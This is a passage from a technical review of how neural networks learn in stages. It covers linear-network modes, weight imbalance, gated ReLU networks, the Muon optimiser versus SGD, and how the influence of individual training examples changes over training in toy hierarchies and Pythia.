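A language model predicts the next word of a text, and without any context its best prediction is to give each word a probability equal to how often it occurs. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) points out that this word-frequency distribution can go directly into the bias of the output layer, which makes it the counterpart of the average answer. Models learn the distribution in training even if it isn't put there beforehand. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), the predictions of all four models tested came close to the word frequencies early in training and then moved away from them.

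Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and used three architectures. Their predictions matched word frequencies most closely at first, then the frequencies of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. The start of this sequence closely resembles the toy case, but the later steps involve longer contexts rather than narrower categories.

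In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a setup closer to the toy datasets. They trained a language model with 44 million parameters on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthdate, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home. The model quickly learned how common each value was, such as which birthplaces occurred most often, and made nearly the same prediction for everyone. Its loss then plateaued at the level of an ideal model with no information about individuals. It learned facts about individuals, such as where each person was born, only after this plateau.

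Unlike the optimal constant solution, the model's predictions in the first phase already depend on the question. It predicts places for a birthplace and companies for an employer, and ignores only the name. The plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, also has a different explanation from the one for linear networks. During it, the model was developing the attention patterns (which determine which earlier words a prediction draws on) that link a fact to a name. When Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had passed the plateau, the new model had no plateau. The biographies also contain no category tree, so they test the step from the average to the individual with no levels in between.

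As soon as their model learned facts about the people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in that data. Further training on the same people does not correct these errors, unlike the error that salmon can fly, which concerns an item in the training data.

The best parallel so far for an error that rises and falls comes from *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), which tests models on unfinished sentences that mention one name twice and another once. In one of them, Mary and John go to a shop, John hands somebody a drink, and the next word should be Mary. The Pythia models, which have many public checkpoints, start out choosing the correct name about 50% of the time. The 160-million-parameter model then drops to 31.7% at training step 2,000, before recovering to nearly 100%. Meanwhile, its loss on ordinary text keeps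 falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Nine further training runs, with different random seeds, data order or starting weights, all fell below 50% too.

As with the salmon error, the cause is that two contributions with opposite signs develop at different times. Attention heads, the components that move information between words, first learn to copy the repeated name to the output. The head that later suppresses that name most has little effect at the low point, when it directs less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". A thousand steps later, it directs 85% of its attention there. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced this head's weights at the low point with its final weights, the model's accuracy rose to 68.7%.

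The parallel is limited, since nobody has derived the order from the strength of patterns in the text, and Dahiya and Blondin say that they don't know why copying develops first. The mistaken preference is also weak. At the low point, the 160-million-parameter model gives the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, so most of the probability goes to other words. Similar reversals inside GPT-2 and OLMo models suggest that the pattern is fairly common, but different heads may be responsible.

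Evidence from grammar is more mixed. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) tracks how readily models extend a verb pattern too far, as a child might by using "cry" to mean "make someone cry". This tendency goes up and down during training, but the curves average over many sentences, so they don't show whether any particular mistake appears and then disappears, as the salmon mistake does.

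Other early mistakes persist throughout training. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tests OPT, a family of language models from Meta, on BLiMP, which consists of pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In nearly a third of BLiMP's categories, OPT consistently gives the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability, and this preference usually appears early and then stabilises. The four-item network can also keep making an error if it has too few hidden units. With only two, its output for whether a salmon can fly stays at 0.5 however long it trains.

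## Starting weights, nonlinear units and the choice of optimiser

The calculation that predicts broad-first learning and its accompanying errors assumes small, balanced starting weights, linear units and plain gradient descent. Most practical networks violate at least two of these assumptions. Changes to the starting weights are the easiest to analyse mathematically, because the equations for a linear network still hold and only their initial values change.

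### When one layer starts larger than the other

In the standard solution, each mode has a strength $c$ in the first layer and $d$ in the second, and the two start out nearly equal. Suppose that they don't. Since training never changes the difference $\delta = d^2 - c^2$, the imbalance lasts throughout. The mode's overall strength is $a = cd$, and a little algebra gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = \sqrt{\delta^2+4a^2}\;(s-a).$$

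With $\delta = 0$, the square root is $2a$, so each mode learns slowly until its own strength has grown. If $\delta$ is much larger than the singular values, the square root is nearly constant. Every mode then closes the same fraction of its remaining gap in each unit of time, as in a shallow network, because the larger layer barely changes and only the smaller one learns.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the equations for the whole range between these two extremes. Researchers call the ordered extreme the rich regime and the other one the lazy regime. For the four-item network, the equation gives these half-learning times:

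| Imbalance $\delta$ | Average | Animal versus plant | Each species distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.92τ | 2.82τ | 4.61τ |
| 0.1 or −0.1 | 0.88τ | 1.22τ | 1.82τ |
| 2 or −2 | 0.28τ | 0.31τ | 0.33τ |
| 10 or −10 | 0.068τ | 0.069τ | 0.069τ |

The first row starts from a strength of 0.0001. The others start from zero, where an unbalanced network can still learn. A small imbalance speeds up every stage without changing their order. By $\delta = 2$ the stages are so close together that a plot of the loss would show a single smooth drop.

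The sign of $\delta$ makes no difference to these times, but it greatly affects the hidden representations. At the end of training, the squared strength of a mode in the first layer is $\sqrt{s^2+\delta^2/4}-\delta/2$. The next table uses this expression to compare the canary's distance from the oak with its distance from the salmon. It also gives the result of teaching the trained network a new fact about the oak, calculated with the formula in the previous section.

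| Imbalance $\delta$ | Canary–oak distance ÷ canary–salmon distance | New fact about the oak: output for the rose | Output for the canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (input layer larger) | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| −2 | 1.06 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 1.17 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 10 (output layer larger) | 1.40 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

If the input layer starts with large weights, the four items stay almost equally far apart in the hidden layer, as they were in the one-hot input, and all the learning happens in the output layer. If the output layer starts with large weights and the input layer with small ones, the input layer has to learn the structure of the table. The tree in the hidden layer is then clearer than in the balanced network, even though this network learned all its distinctions at almost the same time. A tree in a trained network's hidden layer is therefore not evidence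 that the network learned broad distinctions first.

Dominé and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations. They trained networks on a category tree, added a new feature for one item, and adjusted only the weights to that feature. Networks that started with larger weights in the output layer than in the input layer generalised the feature to other items according to the tree's structure, and did so better as the imbalance grew. Networks with larger input weights didn't generalise it this way.

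These tables assume starting weights that already line up with the modes. Without that assumption, the number of units in each layer matters too. For example, if the four-item network has four hidden units instead of 16, the output layer can fit the table on its own when the input layer starts with large weights. When the output layer starts with large weights instead, its random weights restrict the network's outputs to a four-dimensional subspace of the seven-dimensional output space, and the correct answers don't lie in that subspace. The network then quickly learns what it can within this restriction, and adapts its output layer only after a delay that depends on the imbalance between the layers.

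LeCun initialisation, a common method, sets the variance of each weight according to how many inputs its unit has. In very wide networks, this produces almost exactly the uniform imbalance that the theory assumes.

### Large random weights

When Dominé and colleagues trained a network on the category tree with large random starting weights in both layers, its hidden representations showed no sign of the tree. The hidden layer starts with so much random activity that small changes to many weights are enough to fit the table, so the representations stay roughly as they started. Two networks with different random starting weights can therefore give identical answers but have different representations. In extremely wide networks, the randomness averages out and every pair of items ends up about equally far apart.

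Large starting weights alone don't cause this, because if they are exactly balanced, the final representations have the same structure as with small starting weights. Balanced networks ($\delta = 0$) also have the lowest expected error when random noise disturbs the trained weights, at least in networks with as many inputs as outputs.

### Networks that have already learned something

A network with prior knowledge starts with weights that are neither small nor lined up with the new table. In 2022 Lukas Braun and colleagues found an exact solution for balanced networks of this kind, and Dominé and colleagues extended it to unbalanced ones. The method tracks three tables instead of the individual weights: the similarities between items in the hidden layer ($W_1^TW_1$), the similarities between features ($W_2W_2^T$), and the network's current answers ($W_2W_1$). Together these satisfy one equation,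 whose solution requires only their starting values.

Very little prior knowledge is enough to change the order of learning. In the four-item network, the animal–plant distinction starts at a strength of 0.0001 and is half-learned at 2.82τ. A species distinction is half-learned at the same time if it starts at 0.0036 instead of 0.0001. This higher starting strength changes each output by at most 0.002, so anyone looking at the outputs before training would conclude that the network had learned nothing.

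Old knowledge can prevent new learning. Suppose that a balanced network has learned to distinguish animals from plants, and the facts then reverse, so that plants move and animals have roots. The mode's target changes from $s$ to $-s$, but $c$ and $d$ stay equal, so their product can't become negative. The network unlearns the old distinction, approaches the saddle point at zero and stays there. In simulations, rounding errors eventually push it away, but extremely slowly. An unbalanced network can learn the reversed facts because either $c$ or $d$ can change sign while the other is still large. Whatever the value of $\delta$, though, training on a second task can still make the network forget the first.

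### Gated networks and the neural race

A nonlinear network has no single product $W_2W_1$ to compare with the data. A ReLU, a common nonlinear unit, outputs its total input if that total is positive and zero otherwise. But for any one input to the network, each ReLU is either off or behaves exactly like a linear unit, and a theory can build on this fact.

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies gated deep linear networks, in which gates set by the experimenter turn parts of an otherwise linear network on or off for each input. Each pathway from input to output learns like a deep linear network trained only on the examples for which its gates are open. A pathway learns faster when those examples have large singular values and when it shares layers with many other pathways, because every pathway through a layer adds its own correction to that layer's weights.

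These networks can solve problems that linear ones can't, such as exclusive-or, where the answer depends on whether two inputs agree. A gated network with one pathway for each of the four cases solves it, and its calculated learning curve closely follows that of an ordinary ReLU network.

Their main test was a routing task built on a table of four items and seven features with the structure of a category tree. The task has seven input domains and seven output domains, like seven languages for naming the canary, salmon, oak and rose, and seven more for listing their features. Each domain has its own weights, and all the domains connect through a shared middle layer. The researchers trained the network on each input domain with only four of the seven output domains. The network then gave the right features on all 49 routes, including the 21 it had not been trained on.

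The network could have fitted the training data just as well by giving every route a private set of connections within the middle layer. To explain why it didn't, Saxe and colleagues compared how quickly the two solutions are learned. If $P$ routes share the same connections, the middle layer learns at a rate proportional to $P$, and the input and output layers at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{P}$. Full sharing across 49 routes therefore makes the middle layer learn 49 times as fast as it would with private connections, and the outer layers seven times as fast. Both solutions reduce the same error, and the shared one removes it before the private connections have grown. The four-item network learns the animal–plant distinction before the species distinctions for a similar reason, since more items contribute corrections to it.

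The advantage is smaller when fewer routes are in use. In simulations with ten domains, networks reliably learned the shared solution once training covered about 40% of the routes. Tests on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with rotated images and shuffled labels as the domains, found a similar threshold with up to 10,000 routes. Learning the shared solution also depends on small starting weights. Networks that started with large weights fitted every route they were trained on but failed on the rest.

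However, the experimenter opens the correct gates in a gated network, even for routes outside the training data, so the network never has to learn which domains are relevant.

### ReLU networks find their own gates

A ReLU network uses the same weights to carry information and to set its gates, which turn units on or off. Jarvis and colleagues looked for gated networks that learn exactly as a given ReLU network does. Such a network always exists, because you can copy the on–off pattern of every unit, but it helps explain the ReLU network's learning only if there are few distinct patterns.

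In their first example, four points follow the exclusive-or rule in two dimensions but are also separated by a gap of width $2\Delta$ in a third, so a linear boundary would be enough. One gated network has a pathway for each answer and learns the linear boundary, while another has a pathway for each point. The ReLU network always behaved like whichever of the two was faster. When $\Delta$ is below $\sqrt{2/3}$ (about 0.82), the network with a pathway for each point is faster, so the ReLU network learns a nonlinear boundary that it doesn't need.

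Their second example is closer to Rumelhart's network. The input names an item and one of three contexts. Some features form a category tree and apply in every context, while three other groups each apply in only one. The network has no hidden units reserved for a single context. The matching gated network has a common pathway that is always open, which learns the average across the dataset, and three more that are each open in two of the three contexts and learn what remains. Because these pathways also produce answers that are wrong for the current context, they have to cancel one another's errors.

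Learning speed again explains this, because removing inputs, outputs or examples from a pathway tends to reduce its largest singular value, so a pathway reserved for one context would learn more slowly. Jarvis and colleagues proved that only one gated network (apart from relabelled versions of it) matches the ReLU network's loss, although the last step of the proof was to simulate the two remaining candidates and pick the one that fit. With four or five contexts, each contextual pathway was open in all but one.

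The match is less exact with a second hidden layer. The timing of the stages varied across 100 runs because the weights took different amounts of time to align with the data. Learning still happened in stages, with the common pathway appearing at around epoch 500 and the contextual ones only at around epoch 12,000.

The strongest pattern still comes first in these nonlinear networks, but its strength depends on which examples pass through the same units. Zhang and colleagues take the more general view that a network learns solutions that need few units before solutions that need many, where the units are hidden units, convolutional filters or attention heads, depending on the architecture. In a linear network trained on a category tree, each extra unit that a solution uses adds the next mode, so the simplest solutions capture the broadest distinctions. In other networks, a narrow distinction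 may be simpler than a broad one, for example if the narrow one needs one filter and the broad one needs five.

For deep ReLU networks, the proofs cover only the beginning of training. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* shows that a single pattern dominates the later layers of the best direction for leaving the first saddle point. In layer $\ell$, the largest singular value is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other, so the guaranteed ratio is only two at layer 16.

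### Muon and equal growth

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Under gradient descent, a strong mode grows quickly because it produces a large gradient.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes that advantage. The gradient for a layer is a table of numbers, so it has a singular value decomposition. Muon keeps the patterns in the decomposition and sets all their singular values to about 1, so a weak pattern changes the weights as much as a strong one. It uses a fast approximation and averages over recent gradients. The idealised version, spectral gradient descent, does the calculation exactly and without averaging.

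Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare its learning curves with those of gradient descent, building on earlier work by Bhavya Vasudeva and colleagues. In a linear network with one hidden layer, $c$ and $d$ both grow at the same constant rate for every mode. With time in suitable units and starting weights close to zero, the strength of a mode is

$$a(t) = \min(t^2,\, s).$$

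All the modes grow together, and each one stops when it reaches its target, at time $\sqrt{s}$. The weakest mode therefore finishes first. On the four-item table, this gives:

| Time | Average | Animal versus plant | Each species distinction | Canary "can move" | Canary "can fly" | Salmon "can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 14% | 25% | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 38% | 58% | 100% | 0.48 | 0.74 | −0.26 |
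| 1.32 | 65% | 100% | 100% | 0.83 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| 1.63 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At time 1 the species distinctions are fully learned, but animal versus plant is only 58% learned. The network's output for the canary is therefore higher for flying than for moving. The error in the salmon's "can fly" output has also changed sign. Under gradient descent this output rises to about 0.43 before falling back, but here it drops to −0.26, because the mode that subtracts flight from the salmon finishes before the two that add it.

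In the hidden representations, too, individual items separate first and the groups form afterwards, the reverse of progressive differentiation. Until time 1 all the modes have equal strength, so the four items are equally far apart and their distances don't reflect the tree. After that, the canary and the salmon stay 1.41 apart, while the distance between the canary and the oak grows from 1.41 to 1.65.

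This calculation is for an ideal case, with infinitely small steps and weights that line up with the modes from the start. With steps of ordinary size, a finished mode's strength keeps jumping back and forth around its target, because the optimiser enlarges any remaining error, however small, to a full step.

### A digit and a pixel

To test whether a nonlinear network behaves similarly, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit. A network could classify the training images by the shape of the digit or by the pixel. They trained one small convolutional network with a full version of Muon and another with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. To see which cue each network relied on, they tested it on images where the pixel was in the position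 for a different digit.

The SGD network relied on the digit alone for much longer, and still favoured it at the end of training. The Muon network, trained on the same data, began to use the pixel early and ended up favouring it. Both cues were present in the last hidden layer of both networks, so the optimisers differed in how much weight they gave each cue. The curves looked much like those of a strong and a weak mode in a linear network. That comparison is only qualitative, because the researchers chose the strengths of the two hypothetical modes themselves.

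SGD gave the better result here if we treat the pixel as a nuisance, such as a scanner's mark on a medical image. Making the pixel brighter reversed the ranking, because a bright pixel is a stronger pattern than the digit. SGD learned the pixel first and came to depend on it, while Muon learned the digit alongside it. Learning the strongest pattern first therefore helps only if that pattern is the one you want. In a category tree it usually is, since broad distinctions hold for many items, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this for other data.

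### The routing task with Muon's idealised form

Dragutinović and colleagues repeated the seven-domain routing task, training each input domain with only two output domains. SGD again produced the right answers on all 49 routes. Spectral gradient descent learned the 14 routes it was trained on perfectly but failed on the others. The middle layer of the SGD network used about four patterns, one for each dimension of the underlying table, while that of the spectral gradient descent network used many more.

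The neural race explains the failure. Gradient descent learns a shared solution faster because every route contributes a correction to it. Spectral gradient descent rescales all corrections to the same size, which removes this advantage, so the outcome depends on the random starting weights. SGD succeeded here with 29% of the routes, so the 40% from the earlier simulations isn't a fixed threshold.

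A similar result appeared in a two-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind most language models. The model had to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers, and its training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. It could also handle a step of −2 when trained with SGD, but not when trained with Muon. This result is fragile, because SGD lost its advantage when the model used cross-entropy loss, layer normalisation or the usual feed-forward layers, all of which are standard in large language models.

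Muon did better in other studies. Vasudeva and colleagues found that it learns rare classes more evenly than other optimisers, and Shuche Wang and colleagues found that it beats Adam, the long-standing default, at memorising facts that seldom appear in the training data. Rare facts produce weak modes, which gradient descent learns last. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026), which was written almost entirely by an AI system, reports mixed results. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, a variant of Adam, in a small language model, but AdamW did better in a small image model of matched design.

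### Noise from small batches

If ordered learning is useful, Muon's success in practice is puzzling. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) proposes that noise in the gradient partly restores the order. The calculation above leaves out this noise because it uses the exact gradient over the whole dataset, whereas real training uses a small batch at each step.

For a single mode, spectral gradient descent looks only at the sign of the remaining error. Suppose that this error is 0.1 and the noise is typically ten times larger. The noisy error is then positive only slightly more than half of the time, so most steps cancel, and the average step is small. With an error of 0.2, the average step is about twice as large. The noise thus makes the average step proportional to the error again, as in gradient descent. When the noise is large, and apart from a change of time scale that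 affects all modes equally, the strength of a mode follows

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \sqrt{a}\,(s-a).$$

This rule has $\sqrt{a}$ where gradient descent has $a$, so small strengths slow a mode's learning less and the stages overlap more. The next table compares the three rules on the four-item data when the species distinctions are half-learned. The first row again starts from a strength of 0.0001, and the others start from practically zero.

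| Training rule | Average | Animal versus plant | Salmon "can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 100% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Spectral, with large noise | 80% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Spectral, without noise | 19% | 29% | −0.13 |

With noise, the network is again further ahead on the broad distinctions and the salmon's error has its usual sign, but the network still learns all its distinctions at once. Extra layers increase the separation between them. With $L$ layers of weights, the factor $\sqrt{a}$ becomes $a^{1-1/L}$, which approaches the factor for two-layer gradient descent as $L$ grows.

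The derivation requires uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that are balanced and lined up with the modes. The noise must be large compared with the gradient and equally strong in all directions, and it must shrink as the loss falls. Real batch noise, however, is concentrated in a few directions. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest this may be why their simulations with real batches show longer delays between modes than the equation predicts. The exact shape of the noise distribution matters less, since the argument also holds for distributions with extreme outliers.

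Their evidence from larger networks is indirect. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of patterns that a weight matrix makes substantial use of, at the end of training, and a final rank doesn't show the order in which a network learned anything. In an image transformer trained on ImageNet with Muon, smaller batches gave lower ranks, and in one part of the attention mechanism the rank rose by about 42% from the smallest batches to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% if the learning rate grew with the batch. The direction of both results fits the theory.

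Small batches don't always restore the benefits of ordered learning. In the routing task, each step used 14 examples, one for each practised route, and spectral gradient descent still failed to find the shared solution. The Muon network that came to favour the pixel used batches of 64.

### Muon and Adam in large models

Dragutinović and colleagues say that Muon has been used to train the large language model DeepSeek-V4 and in NanoChat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source project for training a small chatbot. The developers of GLM-5, another large model, found that Muon worked better when they applied it to each attention head separately rather than to all heads together. This choice matters for the theory because it determines which patterns receive equal treatment. The experiments that compare the order of learning under different optimisers use far smaller networks.

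Much less is known about Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. Because Adam works on single weights and not on whole tables, it can mix the modes, and nobody has derived how their strengths change. Sign descent, a common simplification of Adam, moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. In a network where each mode has its own weights, sign descent is identical to spectral gradient descent, so all the modes grow at the same rate. The equivalence fails in an ordinary network, such as the four-item one, because each mode is spread over many weights.

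The experiments with Adam mostly support the same conclusion. With the pixel at its standard brightness, Adam was also worse than SGD at recognising digits without the pixel. In the cycle task, both Adam and AdamW failed on the missing step of −2. Dragutinović and colleagues then imposed an order by hand, letting AdamW train the first attention head before the second and adding the weights within each head a few at a time. The model then did better on the missing step, although the result varied greatly with the learning rate. They also tried introducing the training examples in a fixed order with Muon, but this didn't help.

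## Which training examples help or hurt at each stage

If a network learns its distinctions in order, the same training example may help it at one stage and hurt it at another. Training on the canary also shifts the network's predictions for the salmon. This helps while the network is learning what animals have in common but hurts once it has to tell the two apart. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Jin Hwa Lee, Matthew Smith, Maxwell Adam and Jesse Hoogland used a toy hierarchy to study this effect. They were testing a tool meant to find which training examples made a large model behave as it does.

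The tool estimates influence, which is how much the loss on one example would change if another example had more weight in training. Negative influence means the loss goes down, so the extra weight helps.

### The classical influence function

Statisticians have calculated influence since the 1970s. Suppose that training has found the weights $w^*$ at the lowest point of the total loss. Giving example $i$ slightly more weight moves that lowest point a little, which changes the loss $\ell_j$ on example $j$ by

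$$\mathrm{IF}(i,j) = -\nabla \ell_j(w^*)^T\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(w^*)$$

per unit of extra weight. Here $\nabla\ell_i$ is the slope of the loss on example $i$, and $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. With only one weight, the shift in $w^*$ is the slope divided by the curvature. In a steep valley the lowest point hardly moves, and in a shallow one it moves a long way. If the valley floor is flat, the curvature is zero and the division is impossible. With many weights, the equivalent of division is inverting $H$, which is impossible if any direction is flat.

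Networks with a hidden layer have many flat directions. Take a single mode with squared error $\tfrac12(s-cd)^2$. Doubling $c$ and halving $d$ leaves the error unchanged, so the best solutions form a curve. At any point on it, the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} d^2 & cd \\ cd & c^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is zero, so it has no inverse. The network in the Lee study has 8 inputs, 50 hidden units and 15 outputs, or 1,150 weights in all, but its table of items and features contains only 120 numbers. At a perfect solution, the loss is therefore flat in 1,030 independent directions.

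The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. For large models, researchers also have to approximate $H$, for example with EK-FAC. But the formula still assumes that training has reached a minimum, and someone studying the order of learning wants to measure influence long before that.

### Influence as a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian. They sample many copies of a network, each with weights slightly different from those of a saved checkpoint, with low-loss copies more common than high-loss ones. They then record each copy's loss on individual examples, such as a dog and a sparrow. If the copies that do badly on the dog also tend to do badly on the sparrow, the dog is a helpful example for the sparrow, because giving the dog more weight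 would make those copies rarer and so lower the average loss on the sparrow.

The Bayesian influence function is the negative covariance of the two losses:

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,j) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\,\ell_j(w)\big), \qquad p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-\beta\sum_k \ell_k(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

The setting $\beta$ determines how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and $\gamma$ determines how close the copies stay to the checkpoint $w^*$. The method produces the copies by running gradient descent from the checkpoint with added noise and a constant pull back towards $w^*$. This works even at checkpoints that are not minima. To a first approximation, the result equals the damped classical influence function.

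Kreer and colleagues compared the Bayesian method with EK-FAC by retraining an image classifier on many random subsets of its data and checking how well each method predicted the resulting losses. The two did about equally well. The Bayesian method did worse when they fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling the model's weights.

### Why influence might change during training

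The Lee study's predictions come from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with flat directions. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. In an ordinary model, the probability gradually concentrates around one solution, but when there are flat directions, most of it can shift abruptly from one region of weight space to another.

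A region's probability depends on its free energy, which for $n$ examples is roughly

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\log n,$$

where a lower value makes the region more probable. $L$ is the average loss at the region's best point. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how precisely the weights must be set. If you halve the amount by which the loss may exceed its minimum, the volume of acceptable weights shrinks by a factor of $2^\lambda$. For one weight with loss $w^2$, $\lambda$ is ½. For the pair $c$ and $d$ above it is also ½, although there are two weights, because only one direction away from the curve of solutions matters.

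With few examples, the formula can favor a region with a small $\lambda$ even if it fits the data less well. As $n$ grows, the loss term dominates. If one region has a loss 0.1 lower than another's but a $\lambda$ that is 5 higher, the formula switches to favoring the lower-loss region at about 280 examples.

Near the switch, the probability is divided between the two regions, or phases, $U$ and $V$. If their shares are $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$ and the average loss on example $i$ in phase $U$ is $\mu_{i,U}$, the covariance splits into two parts:

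$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = \underbrace{\pi_U\mathrm{Cov}_U+\pi_V\mathrm{Cov}_V}_{\text{within phases}} + \underbrace{\pi_U\pi_V(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})}_{\text{between phases}}.$$

The first prediction is that influence can change sign, because two losses may rise and fall together in one phase and move in opposite directions in the other. The second is that influence can peak during a transition, because its between-phase part is zero when one phase has all the probability and largest when the two phases have equal probability. This part is also larger for examples whose loss differs more between the phases.

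However, gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner. The toy network trains on the same eight items in every epoch, so $n$ never grows, and its stages come from saddle points in the loss. Lee and colleagues use the theory to generate predictions to test, and they acknowledge that it has not yet been connected to gradient descent.

### Dog, cat, sparrow and pine

A linear network without bias terms was trained for 10,000 epochs, starting from very small random weights. The tree divides living things into animals and plants, animals into mammals and birds, and mammals into the dog and the cat.

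While the network was learning to distinguish animals from plants, training on the dog example helped it learn the sparrow and hurt its learning of the pine. Once the network began to distinguish mammals from birds, training on the dog also hurt its learning of the sparrow. It kept helping the network learn the cat until the network had to separate the dog from the cat. The harmful influence peaked at about the times when the items' hidden representations split.

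A calculation for a single training step explains most of this pattern. Let $e_i$ be the error on item $i$, meaning its correct features minus the network's predictions, and $h_i$ its hidden representation. With one-hot inputs, a step of gradient descent on item $i$ changes half the squared error on a different item $j$ by about

$$-\lambda\,(e_i\cdot e_j)(h_i\cdot h_j),$$

where $\lambda$ is now the learning rate. The hidden representations overlap positively once the network has begun to learn the average, so the sign depends on whether the two items' errors point the same way. The table gives the value of $e_i\cdot e_j$ for the dog and three other items, assuming that each stage finishes before the next begins. A positive number means that the dog helps.

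| What the network has learned | Cat | Sparrow | Pine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The average | 1.125 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| Animal versus plant | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Mammal versus bird | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Each item has one negative entry, at the point where the network must next learn how that item differs from the dog. By this calculation, training on the dog begins to hurt performance on the sparrow when the network has learned only about 7% of the animal–plant distinction. In the experiment the harm began later, probably because training on the dog also speeds up the learning of that distinction, and this benefit builds up over many steps.

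### Three ways to measure the same influence

The researchers compared the Bayesian estimate with two other measures. One combined the S-shaped learning curves of a linear network with a formula for how a small change in the dog's weight alters the strength and direction of every mode. This formula normally divides by the difference between squared singular values, so modes of equal strength, which a regular tree always has, need separate treatment. The other was leave-one-out retraining, in which they removed the dog, retrained the network from scratch and compared the loss on each remaining item at every epoch.

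Retraining, the formula and the Bayesian estimate all gave curves of similar shape. But the researchers chose the settings for the Bayesian estimate ($\beta$ = 1,000, $\gamma$ = 5,000 and a step size of 0.001) because these settings matched the retraining results best. Its agreement with retraining is therefore weaker evidence than the formula's. The match changed smoothly as they varied the settings, so it doesn't depend on one particular combination. The damped classical influence function showed the same trends, so the toy experiment supports the idea that influence changes during training but doesn't show that measuring it requires the Bayesian version.

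It also gives little support to the explanation of the peaks. When the network learns to distinguish mammals from birds, the squared error falls from 1.25 to 0.5 on the dog and by the same amount on the sparrow. The between-phase covariance for this transition is therefore positive, which would make the dog more helpful to the sparrow. But the experiment found a peak in harm, which must come from something else, such as the changing covariance within each phase. The sampler also stays close to a single checkpoint, while the derivation assumes a distribution that covers both phases.

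Leave-one-out retraining removes an item from the whole run, so it can't show when that item mattered. In another test, the researchers removed the dog for 100 epochs at a time, with starting points 200 epochs apart, and added up the change in loss during each window. Removing the dog raised the loss on the cat most at around epoch 3,000 and lowered it most at around epoch 6,000, matching the two extremes of the influence curve. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier, as expected for an item that differs from the dog at a higher level of the tree. This test shows when the dog has an immediate effect, but not whether a short absence makes a lasting difference.

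Attribution methods that add up an example's effects over a whole training run could understate its influence if those effects change sign. If the dog helps the sparrow early and hurts it later, the total could be close to zero even though the dog mattered at both stages. The researchers raise this possibility but don't test it.

### Brackets and repeated phrases in Pythia

To look for similar changes in language models, the researchers used public checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter model Pythia-14M. They sorted tokens, which are words or word fragments, by their role in the text. The classes included opening and closing delimiters such as brackets, parts of words, ends of words, formatting and induction patterns. An induction pattern is a repeated pair of tokens. If "the cat" has already appeared, a second "the" makes "cat" a good guess. The researchers measured influence as a correlation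 between losses and averaged it over all pairs of tokens from two classes, excluding pairs of identical tokens.

Opening and closing delimiters helped each other very early in training, but soon began to hurt each other. This resembles the pattern for the dog and the sparrow if the model first learns what delimiters have in common and then how the two kinds differ. That interpretation is plausible, but nobody has derived the stages from the text the way Saxe and colleagues derived them for the toy tree. The results for individual bracket types also complicate it. Later in training, opening and closing brackets of the same type increasingly helped each other if they were curly, square or angle brackets, but not if they were parentheses.

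Induction patterns began to help one another at about step 128. The effect grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. This is in line with an earlier study of when Pythia models acquire induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the transition clearly, so the researchers trained another model of the same size and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on random sequences whose second half repeated the first. The influence between repeated sections of different sequences rose sharply just after the induction heads began to form, while influence involving the unrepeated sections hardly changed.

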